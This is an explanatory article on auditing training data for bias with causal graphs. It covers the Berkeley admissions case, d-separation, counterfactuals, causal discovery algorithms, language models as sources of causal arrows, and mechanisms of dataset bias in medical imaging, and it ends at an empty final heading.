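# Fairness auditing with causal graphs: finding and repairing bias in training data

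## What a fairness audit looks for and how to read a causal graph

A fairness audit examines a decision process, or records of past decisions, to find out whether groups of people are treated differently, by how much, and why. The groups are defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race whose influence on the outcome the auditor wants to know. These audits matter for machine learning because a model that learns from past decisions tends to reproduce the patterns in them. Most audits start from the raw gap, the difference between groups in the rate of some outcome such as admission or hiring (papers also call it total variation or the demographic parity difference). The raw gap is easy to compute, but a biased decision-maker and a difference that arose years before the decision can produce the same number. A causal graph, a diagram of variables joined by arrows from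 cause to effect, helps an auditor tell these explanations apart.

### The Berkeley admissions case

The usual teaching example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, for fall 1973. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed 12,763 applications to 101 departments and interdepartmental programmes in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). The university admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44.3 percent) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (34.6 percent), a raw gap of 9.7 percentage points. With equal chances for both sexes, about 277 more women would have got in, and chance alone would almost never produce a shortfall that large.

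The faculty of each department largely decided who got in, so the next step was to find the departments responsible. Sixteen of the 101 departments either had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Of the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a total deficit of 26 women, and six admitted significantly fewer men, a total deficit of 64 men. Even these outliers may be due to chance. The department with the strongest apparent bias against women had a result that would occur by chance only 69 times in 100,000 in a single department picked at random, but the chance of finding a result that extreme among 85 departments is about 57 in 1,000.

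The shortfall of 277 women arose because men and women had applied to different departments. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but 2 percent of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted many women tended to be harder to get into. Bickel and colleagues therefore recalculated the expected number of women by multiplying each department's overall admission rate by its number of female applicants and adding up the results. By this measure, the university had admitted 60 more women than expected (1,493 against 1,433), a small but statistically significant surplus. Statisticians use the term Simpson's paradox for an association in pooled data that vanishes or reverses within subgroups.

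The same article gives a simpler example, an imaginary university with two departments. The department of "machismatics" admits half of its applicants, 200 of 400 men and 100 of 200 women. The department of "social warfare" admits a third, 50 of 150 men and 150 of 450 women. Neither department favours men or women, yet the university as a whole admits 45 percent of men and 38 percent of women.

Many later discussions use a smaller set of Berkeley figures, and writers sometimes mix the two sets. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, which describes a dataset supplied with the statistical language R, covers only the 4,526 applicants to the six largest departments. These departments admitted 1,198 of 2,691 men (44.5 percent) and 557 of 1,835 women (30.4 percent). The raw gap here is 14.2 points, half as large again as the gap for the whole university. The University of Pennsylvania's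 *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, a teaching page based on a statistics textbook, breaks the figures down by department:

| Department | All applicants | Women's share of applicants | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 585 | 4% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 65% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 792 | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 584 | 67% | 28% | 24% |
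| F | 714 | 48% | 6% | 7% |

Just over half of the men applied to department A or B, which together admitted 64 percent of their applicants. About 93 percent of the women applied to the other four departments, which admitted 26 percent. Differences between men and women within departments are mostly small, and the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) finds a significant difference only in department A, in favour of women. A companion page from the University of Pennsylvania gives each department the same weight for both sexes, which changes the overall admission rates to 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women.

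How much these comparisons can establish depends on what an auditor is looking for. Bickel and colleagues distinguished "bias", an association between sex and the decision too strong to put down to chance, from "discrimination", a decision influenced by the applicant's sex when sex had no bearing on qualifications. To infer discrimination from bias, they had to assume that men and women applying to the same field were equally qualified, which they could not practicably check. They conceded that this assumption was false in its broadest sense, because women had on the whole had less preparation in mathematics, and departments that required more mathematics tended to be easier to enter. They concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole and that the gap came from earlier stages of education. Whether such a gap is acceptable is a separate question, which depends on how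 the causal paths behind it are judged. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that the outcome may still be unfair because of what steered women towards departments that were harder to enter.

### Arrows and the equations behind them

The argument about Berkeley is already causal, and a graph makes its structure explicit. The three variables are sex (X), the protected attribute; the department a person applies to (D); and the admission decision (Y), the outcome. One path runs from sex through department to admission (X → D → Y), and there may also be a direct arrow from sex to admission (X → Y). Bickel and colleagues were in effect asking whether that direct arrow exists.

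A causal graph is based on a structural causal model, which contains one equation for each variable. The equation sets the variable's value from its direct causes and from unobserved factors, such as an applicant's private interests or the impression made at interview. An arrow from sex to admission means that sex may appear in the equation for admission. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) stresses that an arrow only permits an influence, which may turn out to be zero. The strong assumptions are in the missing arrows, because leaving one out rules out the influence altogether. The Berkeley graph has no arrow from admission back to department, which is justified because applicants choose a department before the admission decision. It also includes no hidden factor that affects both department choice and admission, and that assumption is much less certain. The arrows may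 never form a loop, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

Plečko and Bareinboim put numbers on this graph in a stylised model of a university with two departments, arts (D = 0) and science (D = 1). Half the applicants are women (X = 0) and half are men (X = 1), and two equations govern the rest:

P(applies to science) = 0.5 + λX

P(admitted) = 0.1 + αX + βD

The coefficient λ is the extra tendency of men to apply to science, β is the advantage of applying there, and α is any direct advantage that the university gives to men. The raw gap follows in three lines. Half of the women apply to science, so their admission rate is 0.1 + 0.5β. Among men the proportion is 0.5 + λ, so their rate is 0.1 + α + (0.5 + λ)β. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

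raw gap = α + λβ.

The term α belongs to the direct path and the product λβ to the path through the department. The indirect path is a chain with two links, and breaking either link (λ = 0 or β = 0) removes its whole contribution. Very different universities can therefore share a raw gap:

| Setting | Arts, women / men | Science, women / men | Overall, women / men | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
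| α = 0, λ = 0.2, β = 0.7 | 10% / 10% | 80% / 80% | 45% / 59% | 14 points |
| α = 0.14, λ = 0, β = 0.7 | 10% / 24% | 80% / 94% | 45% / 59% | 14 points |

In the first university, admissions decisions ignore sex, and the whole gap arises because more men apply to the easier department. In the second, men and women apply to the same departments in the same proportions, and the whole gap comes from preferential treatment. An auditor who saw only the overall rates could not tell the two apart, even with more applications. (Plečko and Bareinboim's own all-direct version removes the other link by setting β = 0 and keeping λ at 0.2, and the gap is again 14 points.) The 14-point gap matches Berkeley's six large departments, not the university as a whole, and the model's admission rates are invented.

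The formula also shows that a gap of zero is weak evidence of fairness. If λ = 0.2, β = 0.4 and the university penalises men directly, with α = −0.08, the two terms cancel. Both sexes then have an admission rate of 30 percent, although sex affects admission along both paths.

### Open and blocked paths

Comparing men and women within each department would separate the two universities in the table at once. Whether that comparison isolates the direct effect in real data depends on the rest of the graph, and on three positions that a variable can occupy on a path:

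- A mediator lies on a causal path from the protected attribute to the outcome, as department does in sex → department → admission.
- A confounder is a common cause. In fairness work the term, with the letter Z, usually covers any variable that goes along with the protected attribute without being caused by it and that also affects the outcome. Age is an example where the racial groups in a dataset differ in age.
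- A collider has two or more arrows pointing into it. If both talent and family connections help people into a college, then being a student there is a collider.

A path is any unbroken sequence of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. It can carry statistical association when it is open but not when it is blocked. Conditioning on a variable, or holding it fixed, means comparing only people who share its value. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) give the rules for blocking and opening paths in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*. Conditioning on a mediator or a confounder blocks the path on which it lies. A collider blocks its path when left alone, but conditioning on it, or on anything it causes, opens the path. Among the college's students, for example, those without connections must mostly have got in on talent, so talent and connections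 are negatively associated there even if they have no association in the wider population.

If a set of variables blocks every path between X and Y, it "d-separates" them, and X and Y must be statistically independent among people who have the same values for those variables. Data can therefore show that a graph is wrong. Inferring d-separation from independence requires a further assumption, called faithfulness, that influences along different paths do not happen to cancel as they did in the example with α = −0.08.

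In the three-variable Berkeley graph, conditioning on department blocks the indirect path and leaves only the direct arrow. If that arrow is absent, men and women in the same department should have the same chance of admission, and they mostly did. The comparison is valid as long as no unrecorded variable affects both department choice and admission.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the statistician William Kruskal objected to the original analysis on this point. His example of a hidden common cause of department choice and admission was the applicant's state of residence; technical skill would be another. Department then becomes a collider on the path sex → department ← skill → admission, and conditioning on department opens that path.

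Comparing admission rates within departments can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the applicants of each sex are well prepared, and every department admits 60 percent of the well prepared and 20 percent of the rest, whatever their sex. Men choose between science and arts without regard to their preparation, while women apply to science if they are well prepared and to arts otherwise. Science admits 40 percent of its male applicants and 60 percent of its female applicants, while arts admits 40 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women. Each department appears to discriminate, although sex plays no part in any admission decision and both sexes are admitted at 40 percent overall. The comparison can also hide real discrimination. If science admitted only 40 percent of its well-prepared women, its rates for men and women would match even though it was treating equally prepared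 applicants differently by sex.

Bhadane and colleagues worked out what the six-department data can still establish once such a hidden factor is allowed. If sex has no direct effect on admission, the data must satisfy an inequality for each department. It uses two shares of all the men who applied to Berkeley, those who applied to that department and were admitted and those who applied there and were rejected, and the same two shares for women. The larger admitted share plus the larger rejected share cannot exceed 1. If the graph is right, a sum above 1 would prove a direct effect. The highest sum at Berkeley, for department C, is only about 0.32, so the data easily satisfy the inequality. This shows only that *some* model without a direct effect fits the data. Models with a direct effect fit too, so the paper calls the question of fairness "undecidable".

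For department A, the bounds that accompany the test allow the direct effect of being a woman to be anywhere from −84 to +80 percentage points. The range is so wide because the effect is defined for all applicants, as if everyone had applied to department A, and most did not. A quantity is identifiable when the observed data and the assumptions in the graph together fix its value. With a hidden common cause in the graph, the direct effect at Berkeley is not identifiable. The conclusion that the committees were fair therefore depends on Bickel and colleagues leaving out an arrow, as well as on their 12,763 applications.

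### Interventions and counterfactuals

Conditioning selects people who already have a given value of a variable, while an intervention sets the variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. To represent an intervention, the auditor replaces the variable's equation in the model with a constant and deletes every arrow pointing into the variable in the graph. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the rate of the outcome if everyone had the value x, whereas P(Y | X = x) is the rate among the people who actually have it.

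The two can differ sharply when there is a confounder. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, imagine an automated system that decides which teachers to fire, under suspicion of penalising those whose classes started the year at a low level. Here the class's starting level takes the place of the protected attribute. The neighbourhood of the school is a confounder, because it affects both the level of the class and the decision to fire. The firing rates in the example are:

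| | Low-income area | High-income area |
|---|---|---|
| Class started low | 1% | 25% |
| Class started high | 2% | 6.75% |

Half the schools are in low-income areas, but those areas have 80 percent of the low-starting classes, and the system fires almost nobody there. The average firing rate is 5.8 percent both for teachers with low-starting classes and for teachers with high-starting classes, so the raw gap is zero. An intervention that gave every teacher in both kinds of area a low-starting class would make the rate 13 percent, and one that gave every teacher a high-starting class would make it 4.4 percent. This calculation uses the same four rates as the raw averages but weights the two kinds of area equally, as the population does, which removes the link between area and class. The raw averages hid the 25 percent firing rate for teachers with low-starting classes outside low-income areas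 because there were few such teachers.

Counterfactuals concern particular people, such as what would have happened to this applicant if her sex had been different and everything that sex does not influence had stayed the same. An auditor can compute this with a structural causal model by keeping the applicant's unobserved factors fixed, changing X (her sex), and running the equations again.

We can give each applicant to the first stylised university (α = 0, λ = 0.2, β = 0.7) two hidden scores between 0 and 1, one for leaning towards science and one for the interview, with lower scores meaning a stronger leaning and a better impression. A person applies to science if the first score is below 0.5 + λX, and gets in if the second is below 0.1 + αX + βD. A woman with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 applies to arts, because 0.6 is above 0.5, and is rejected, because 0.5 is above 0.1. If she had been a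 man, the threshold for science would have been 0.7, so she would have applied there, and she would have got in because the interview threshold would have been 0.8. If only the sex recorded on her application form had changed, and not the department, she would still have been rejected. Her sex therefore kept her from getting a place, but only through her choice of department.

Applicants like her have a first score between 0.5 and 0.7 and a second between 0.1 and 0.8. They make up 20 percent of 70 percent, or 14 percent, of all women, and they account for the entire raw gap of 14 points. The gap has only direct and indirect parts because this model has no confounder. A confounder would add a spurious part and make the formulas longer.

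No dataset shows an individual's counterfactual outcome, because each applicant has one recorded sex and receives one decision. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem showing that observational data alone almost never determine counterfactual quantities. Any counterfactual estimate in an audit therefore also depends on a causal graph, which someone has to draw and justify.

### Statistical criteria and two recurring datasets

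Much of the fairness literature compares a model's predictions across groups without using a graph. Baer and colleagues describe three common criteria. Demographic parity holds when the model gives a positive prediction to the same share of every group. Equalised odds holds when, among people with the same actual outcome, the model gives a positive prediction to the same share of every group. Calibration by group holds when, among people with the same predicted probability, the outcome occurs at that rate in every group. All three use only the prediction, the actual outcome and the protected attribute, so they don't take into account the path by which the attribute affected the prediction.

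Researchers test both kinds of method on a few public datasets, most often Adult and COMPAS. Adult is an extract from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Audits of Adult usually treat sex as the protected attribute, and the possible mediators include education, occupation and working hours.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. The COMPAS dataset combines these scores for people in Broward County, Florida, with their race, criminal history and later offences. The dataset became a standard test after the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the tool's error rates differed between racial groups. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that the scores were calibrated by race.

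## Drawing the causal graph of a training set

The auditor has to build the causal graph, because training sets do not come with one. Much of the work requires people who know how the records were produced, since they can judge which influences are plausible. The auditor can then check the draft graph against the data, which can contradict some arrows and suggest others.

### From the question to a first draft

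Before drawing the graph, the auditor defines the population, the groups to compare and the outcome. Medical researchers do the same when they cannot run an experiment, as in *Federated causal inference based on real-world observational data sources*, a paper on vaccine effectiveness. The choice of outcome can change the whole graph. With the COMPAS data, the auditor can choose the risk scores to examine the tool, or the later offences to examine the label that a new model would learn to predict. The choice of population also matters. The Berkeley records cover only applicants, so they cannot show what kept other people from applying.

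The auditor then lists the variables that could affect the outcome, whether or not the dataset contains them. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, a guide to causal diagrams, recommends including suspected confounders that nobody measured. At Berkeley these would include mathematical preparation and state of residence. Leaving them out would hide an assumption that readers of the audit might have good reason to dispute.

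The same guide also advises laying out the diagram in time order, from left to right or top to bottom, which it calls "chronological hygiene". Because a later event cannot cause an earlier one, this order settles the direction of many arrows. It also exposes the common mistake of treating a consequence of the protected attribute as a confounder.

People who know the field then propose arrows. *Reflection on modern methods*, written for health services research, divides this work into four phases. Experts brainstorm a first draft, refine it around one outcome, and comment on graphs the research team has built from the literature. The team then combines all the drafts into one or more final graphs. *Building causal models in pain research* used the same phases and drew separate graphs from published studies, researchers and people living with chronic pain. In a hiring audit, recruiters and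 rejected applicants could likewise draw separate graphs, since they know different parts of the process.

If the experts suspect that two variables share an unrecorded cause, the auditor joins them with a two-headed arrow. Plečko and Bareinboim's COMPAS graph has such arrows between race and age and between race and sex. As with ordinary arrows, leaving one out is a stronger assumption than including it.

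Finally, the auditor checks the draft graph against the data by testing whether variables are independent where d-separation implies they should be. A Berkeley graph with no arrow from sex to admission and no hidden common causes fails this test because department A admitted men and women at different rates. The failure does not show how to correct the graph, because either a direct arrow or a hidden common cause of department choice and admission could produce the difference. Plečko and Bareinboim's software for causal fairness analysis includes worked examples of independence tests on Adult and COMPAS.

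### The standard fairness model

Adult has 15 variables, which form 105 pairs, and to draw the full graph an auditor must decide for each pair whether there is an arrow and which way it points. The standard fairness model, a template from Plečko and Bareinboim, requires far fewer decisions. It sorts all variables into the protected attribute X, the confounders Z, the mediators W and the outcome Y. Arrows run from X and Z to both W and Y, and from W to Y, while a two-headed arrow joins X and Z. For Adult, once the auditor has chosen X and Y, they only have to put each of the other 13 variables into Z or W. For COMPAS, with race as X, age and sex go into Z, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge go into W. At Berkeley, department goes into W and Z is empty.

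The template leaves open how the variables inside Z, or inside W, affect one another. Plečko and Bareinboim proved that these inner arrows do not change the effects of X on Y for the population as a whole, for one group within it, or for people with the same confounder values. The formula for the total effect, which is the change in the outcome when an intervention changes X, shows why:

total effect = Σ_z [P(y | X = 1, z) − P(y | X = 0, z)] × P(z)

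The sum runs over combinations of confounder values, such as "woman aged 30". An auditor can count the people with each combination and calculate their outcome rates without knowing whether one confounder affects another. The formulas for direct and indirect effects likewise treat the mediators as a single combined variable. The arrows between mediators matter when the auditor wants to treat two mediators differently, for example by accepting the path through prior offences but objecting to the one through juvenile offences.

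Sorting variables correctly between Z and W matters much more. In the first stylised university, the total effect of sex is 14 points, the whole raw gap, when department is in W. If the auditor puts department in Z by mistake, the formula compares men and women within each department, where their rates are equal, and the total effect is zero. Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) show the same thing algebraically in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, using two graphs that differ only in the direction of one arrow. The right group is not always obvious. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, but if housing discrimination affects where people live, zip code is a mediator in an audit by race.

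The template also assumes that X and Z may share hidden causes, as may the variables within Z or within W, but that no other pair of groups does (X and W, X and Y, Z and W, Z and Y, W and Y). Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley analysis concerned a hidden common cause of W and Y. If he was right, an auditor can still compute the total effect of sex on admission but cannot split it into direct and indirect parts. Independence tests cannot check these assumptions, because the template joins every pair of groups and so implies no independence between them that data could contradict.

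The template suits automated tools because it needs so little input. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, present FAIRMIND, a prototype that uses the template, computes the effects in a training set and has a language model write the report. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses a partly known graph over clusters of variables, which is an intermediate option between the template and a full graph. Time order is one practical guide to forming the clusters.

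### How algorithms learn arrows from data

An auditor who needs more detail than the template provides can use causal discovery algorithms, which infer a graph from patterns in the data. These algorithms fall into three families.

Constraint-based algorithms rely on independence tests. The best known, PC, starts with an undirected edge between every pair of variables. It tests each pair for independence, first in the whole dataset and then among people who share values of other variables. Whenever a pair is independent, PC deletes the edge and stores the variables it held fixed. It then uses the stored variables to find colliders. In the earlier college example, PC can delete the edge between talent and connections without holding college attendance fixed, so college must be a collider, and both arrows point to it. PC then directs any other edge that would create a new collider if it pointed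 the other way.

This procedure can leave edges undirected, as a simplified Berkeley shows. Suppose that sex and admission are independent within departments. PC deletes the edge between them and keeps sex – department – admission. Department is not a collider, because holding it fixed made the other two independent. Three graphs remain possible:

- sex → department → admission
- sex ← department ← admission
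- sex ← department → admission

All three graphs can produce exactly the same frequencies. For example, P(sex) × P(department | sex) equals P(department) × P(sex | department) by Bayes' rule, so the first arrow can point either way. Collecting more applications would not show which graph is right. Anyone can reject the last two graphs because they know that choosing a department does not change an applicant's sex, but they did not learn this from the data.

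PC assumes that the dataset contains every common cause of its variables. Its extension FCI drops this assumption. FCI's output can include two-headed arrows for hidden common causes and edges with undetermined ends.

Score-based algorithms search for the graph that scores best on a criterion such as the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit to the data and penalises extra parameters. Hill climbing starts with no edges and repeatedly adds or deletes the edge that improves the score most, until no change helps. It can stop at a graph that scores better than any graph one edge change away but is not the best overall. Greedy equivalence search (GES) first adds edges, then removes them. It searches among classes of graphs that fit the data equally well, so it also leaves some edges undirected.

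Functional algorithms make stronger assumptions about the equations to find the direction of more arrows. LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise that does not follow a bell curve. Suppose a cause C and some noise N are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the effect is E = C + N. If an analyst predicts E from C, the error comes from N alone and has the same spread whatever the value of C. If the analyst predicts C from E, the best straight line is E/2, which leaves an error of (C − N)/2. When E is 2, C and N must both be 1 and the error is zero, but when E is 1 the error can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The error depends on E, so this direction is wrong. If C and N both followed bell curves, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and the analyst could not tell which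 was right.

Binkytė and colleagues tested these methods on 100,000 rows of synthetic data generated from a linear causal graph with six variables and seven edges. With Gaussian noise, PC, FCI and GES all found the seven edges, directed four correctly and left three undirected. LiNGAM directed every edge but got the graph wrong. With uniform noise, LiNGAM recovered the whole graph. They could not use LiNGAM on Adult or COMPAS, which mix categorical and numerical variables, and the other algorithms they used produced conflicting graphs for Adult. Maasch, Gan and colleagues also warn that learning a whole graph can give unstable results on limited data. Their method, LD3, looks only for the direct causes of the outcome, which is enough to check for a direct edge from the protected attribute.

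### Adding what the auditor already knows

Time order can direct edges that the data leave undirected. The auditor sorts the variables into tiers, and variables in a later tier cannot cause variables in an earlier one. This directs every edge between tiers, which may in turn direct other edges, as *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) demonstrates. In the six-variable graph, knowing that the first variable came before the second would direct the edge between them. The next edge would then have to run from the second variable to the third, because the opposite direction would create a new collider. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) similarly used outside knowledge on data about school students. The researchers specified that age affects which school a student attends and whether the student gets extra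 support, and that nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute.

Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, argue that almost every fairness audit can start by sorting the variables into three tiers. Protected attributes come first, because nothing in the setting can change them. Education, for example, does not change a student's gender. The outcome comes last, and all other variables go in between. The researchers adapted one algorithm from each family to use the tiers. From the start, hill climbing and LiNGAM exclude any arrow that the tiers forbid. PC uses the tiers only at the end, to direct edges that are still undirected, so its graph may contain an impossible arrow from an earlier step.

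They tested the idea on eight networks of 5 to 37 variables with known arrows. Five were standard test networks (Asia, Earthquake, Sachs, Alarm and Insurance), in which they picked some variables without causes to serve as protected attributes and one without effects to serve as the outcome. They made up the other three, which had continuous data and, in two cases, non-linear relationships. For each network they drew 30 samples at each of three sizes (500, 1,000 and 10,000 rows) and ran every algorithm with and without the tiers, which makes 4,320 learned graphs. The results below are proportions of the number of edges in the true graph:

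| Algorithm | Correct edges, no tiers | Correct edges, with tiers | Wrong edges, no tiers | Wrong edges, with tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Hill climbing | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LiNGAM | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

For a true graph with 20 arrows, hill climbing with tiers would get about 15 right and add 4 wrong ones, compared with 12 right and 8 wrong without tiers. Roughly one arrow in five was therefore wrong even in the graphs from the best method. The two PC figures for correct edges are not directly comparable, because the researchers scored PC against the best partly directed graph it could have found, and that graph has more directed edges when the tiers are available.

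More data helped the algorithms find true edges but did not reduce the proportion of wrong ones, which, with tiers, rose from 0.33 at 500 rows to 0.41 at 10,000. In the breakdown by sample size, the figure of 0.49 for the proportion of correct edges with tiers at 500 rows looks doubtful. It is lower than the 0.54 without tiers, and the with-tiers figures average 0.61 across the sample sizes but 0.66 across the algorithms, although both averages should cover the same runs. Some networks were also much harder than others, with the average proportion of correct edges ranging from 0.44 for Sachs to 0.93 for Earthquake.

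Cohausz and colleagues also sorted protected attributes into classes by their paths to the outcome. Hill climbing with tiers found more than 75 percent of the attributes with a directed path to the outcome, although adding tiers improved the sorting less than it improved the graphs.

The design favoured the tiers because the researchers chose protected attributes that had no causes in the true graph, so every arrow the tiers ruled out was wrong. In a real audit, a tier can be mistaken. For instance, a dangerous job can cause a disability, so a rule that nothing affects disability would remove a true arrow. The researchers also caution that real data, with missing values and unrecorded variables, could be harder for the algorithms.

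The workshop paper did not test how well the learned graphs reveal the paths along which unfair influence may travel, leaving that for later work. *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning* (2025), a journal article by the same three researchers, evaluates the graphs and their consequences for fairness assessments in more detail, and finds that background knowledge improves both. It also discusses how the context of a decision should shape the assessment, and calls for including the people the decision affects. An auditor can also correct a learned graph by hand, as users do in D-BIAS, an interactive tool for repairing data.

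### Language models as a source of arrows

A language model can propose arrows from the variables' names alone. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (Zanna and Sano, 2025) tested this on an invented graph with the 15 variables of the Adult dataset and 28 arrows. Zanna and Sano generated data from the graph and added noise, mislabelled categories and a hidden common cause. In one language-model method, they asked the model about every pair of variables. In another, they asked it which variables have no causes and worked outwards from those. Their hybrid method used the model's confidence and statistical associations in the data to choose which pair to ask about next.

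| Method | Arrows drawn | Share of drawn arrows that were correct | Share of true arrows found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 33 | 35% | 42% |
| GES | 44 | 37% | 58% |
| Language model, every pair | 69 | 33% | 81% |
| Language model, working outwards | 64 | 33% | 75% |
| Hybrid | 17 | 79% | 46% |

The language model on its own found most of the true arrows but drew more than twice as many arrows as the true graph contained. In the true graph, sex and race affect income directly and age does not. Only the hybrid method got all three of these relationships right. Both methods that relied on the language model alone added a false arrow from age to income, while PC and GES missed the true arrows from sex and race.

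That result probably overstates how well the hybrid works. Zanna and Sano tried many settings and reported the best-performing ones, which they could identify only because they knew the true graph. They also based that graph on causal links from earlier fairness research, which gives an advantage to a language model trained on the same literature. With less familiar variables, that advantage can disappear. On a network of 221 variables about nerve pain, the method that worked outwards found none of the 770 arrows. Zanna and Sano also warn that a model trained on web text may propose arrows that reflect stereotypes, which would be especially damaging in an audit of the effects of sex or race.

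A model may also have memorised the test graphs. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) tested this by asking gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to list the arrows of several published networks. The model reproduced Asia, one of the eight networks in the tier experiments, almost perfectly, but showed little or no memory of the others, including Alarm. *DMCD* (2026), which presents another method that combines a language model with statistical tests, also checked for memorisation and found no evidence that it explained the method's results. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) reduces the risk by using randomly generated graphs with variables from a large database of causal relations. Its method treats each proposed arrow as an assumption that other evidence can overturn.

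Sorting variables into the roles of the standard fairness model is easier than drawing every arrow. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model for the sorting. The user picks the protected attribute, the language model assigns roles to the other variables and orders the outcomes, and a fixed rule draws the arrows. The researchers set up a test with five language models and 12 reference graphs, but ten of those graphs began as drafts written with a language model's help, so a high score would partly measure agreement between language models.

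*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) takes the strictest view. On that view, an auditor could show a model's suggestions to the experts during brainstorming but would need other grounds for keeping any arrow.

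## Finding where bias enters the data

The auditor uses the causal graph to list the open paths between the protected attribute and the recorded outcome, then examines what happened at each arrow to produce the data. A path may run through a real difference between groups, how a feature was measured, or how the outcome was recorded. Some paths are open only because certain people are missing from the dataset. These sources of disparity need different repairs.

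### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Medical imaging offers clear examples because the disease, the scan and the diagnosis on file are separate things. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that learns to diagnose a disease from scans. Nobody can observe the disease itself, so the model is trained on labels such as biopsy results. The paper divides each scan into disease features, which the disease causes, and group features, which the protected attribute causes. Skin pigmentation is a group feature if the attribute is race, as are traces left by a local hospital's scanner if the attribute is where patients live.

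In a dataset without bias, the graph has two unconnected parts:

- protected attribute → group features
- disease features ← disease → label

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, define the no-bias condition as

P(label | disease features, group features) = P(label | disease features).

In words, the group features add nothing to what the disease features already reveal about the label. A perfect model trained on such data would ignore them. A path from the protected attribute to the disease, the disease features or the label breaks the condition, which gives three mechanisms. Jones and colleagues illustrate each with one fair and one unfair case:

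| Mechanism | Added arrow | Fair case | Unfair case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence disparity | attribute → disease | Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease | Unequal access to dermatology clinics distorts how common a skin disease appears in each racial group |
| Presentation disparity | attribute → disease features | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of breast density | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease than others |
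| Annotation disparity | attribute → label | Doctors consider age when deciding between osteoporosis and similar diseases | A language model labels X-rays from written reports and reads English better than Spanish |

Under the rules for open paths, the arrow each disparity adds can connect the group features to the label. A prevalence disparity opens the path group features ← attribute → disease → label. Holding the disease features fixed does not block this path because they are not on it. An annotation disparity opens a shorter path that bypasses the disease, group features ← attribute → label. A presentation disparity makes the disease features a collider, with arrows from both the attribute and the disease. Any model that uses the disease features conditions on that collider, which connects the group features to the label. In the ultrasound case, the same scan would imply different things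 about a patient depending on the region it came from.

The data alone are not enough to tell the fair case from the unfair one in any row, which is part of what the researchers call the "no fair lunch" problem. Identifying the mechanism still narrows the choice of repair. For example, collecting data from more patients may correct an unfair prevalence disparity, but an unfair annotation disparity may require new labels.

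Similar faults occur in tabular data. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives an example of measurement bias, the counterpart of a presentation disparity. A lender that uses days worked in the past three years as a proxy for job stability will underrate women who took maternity leave, even if their jobs are as secure as other applicants'.

In *CIPHER*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026) add a variable for whether a patient's scan gets into the dataset. Their graph has four paths from the protected attribute to the image: a direct one, one through the disease, one through inclusion in the dataset, and one through the disease and then inclusion. They generated synthetic scans intended to break all four. Compared with generating scans by disease alone, this narrowed the largest gap in diagnostic performance between subgroups by 35.8 percent on average. One of their labels is misleading, however. They use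 the path through the disease to explain why a collapsed lung looks different in a small chest and a large one, but comparing patients with the same disease blocks that path, so the difference must come through the direct path.

Separating two mechanisms in real data can take an experiment. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, studied why models that outline breast tumours on MRI scans do worse for younger patients. The tumours of younger women might be harder to outline (a presentation disparity), or their labels might be worse (an annotation disparity). The dataset has 1,506 patients, each with an expert outline and an automatic one. The automatic outlines reached a high standard for patients aged 40 or under only 70 percent as often as for the oldest group. The researchers trained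 and scored models with both kinds of outline, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1:

| Outlines used for training | Outlines used for scoring | Gap between best and worst age groups |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.040 |
| Expert | Automatic | 0.056 |
| Automatic | Expert | 0.066 |

Scoring against the automatic outlines exaggerated the gap by 40 percent, and training on them widened the true gap by 66 percent. Poor labels explained only part of the gap, since some of it remained when the researchers used expert outlines throughout. The gap was still 0.036 after they gave every age group the same mix of easy and hard cases. They concluded that the younger patients' cases were intrinsically harder to learn. These patients' tumours were on average 66 percent larger and varied more in size.

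Parikh and colleagues also replaced the expert outlines of the clearest cases with automatic ones, first for young patients and then for older ones. They reported no meaningful effect on the gap, but their figures don't clearly support that. The gap was 0.042 after the change for young patients and 0.057 after the change for older patients, and the second figure is about as large as the gap that automatic scoring produced.

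### When records misstate what people did

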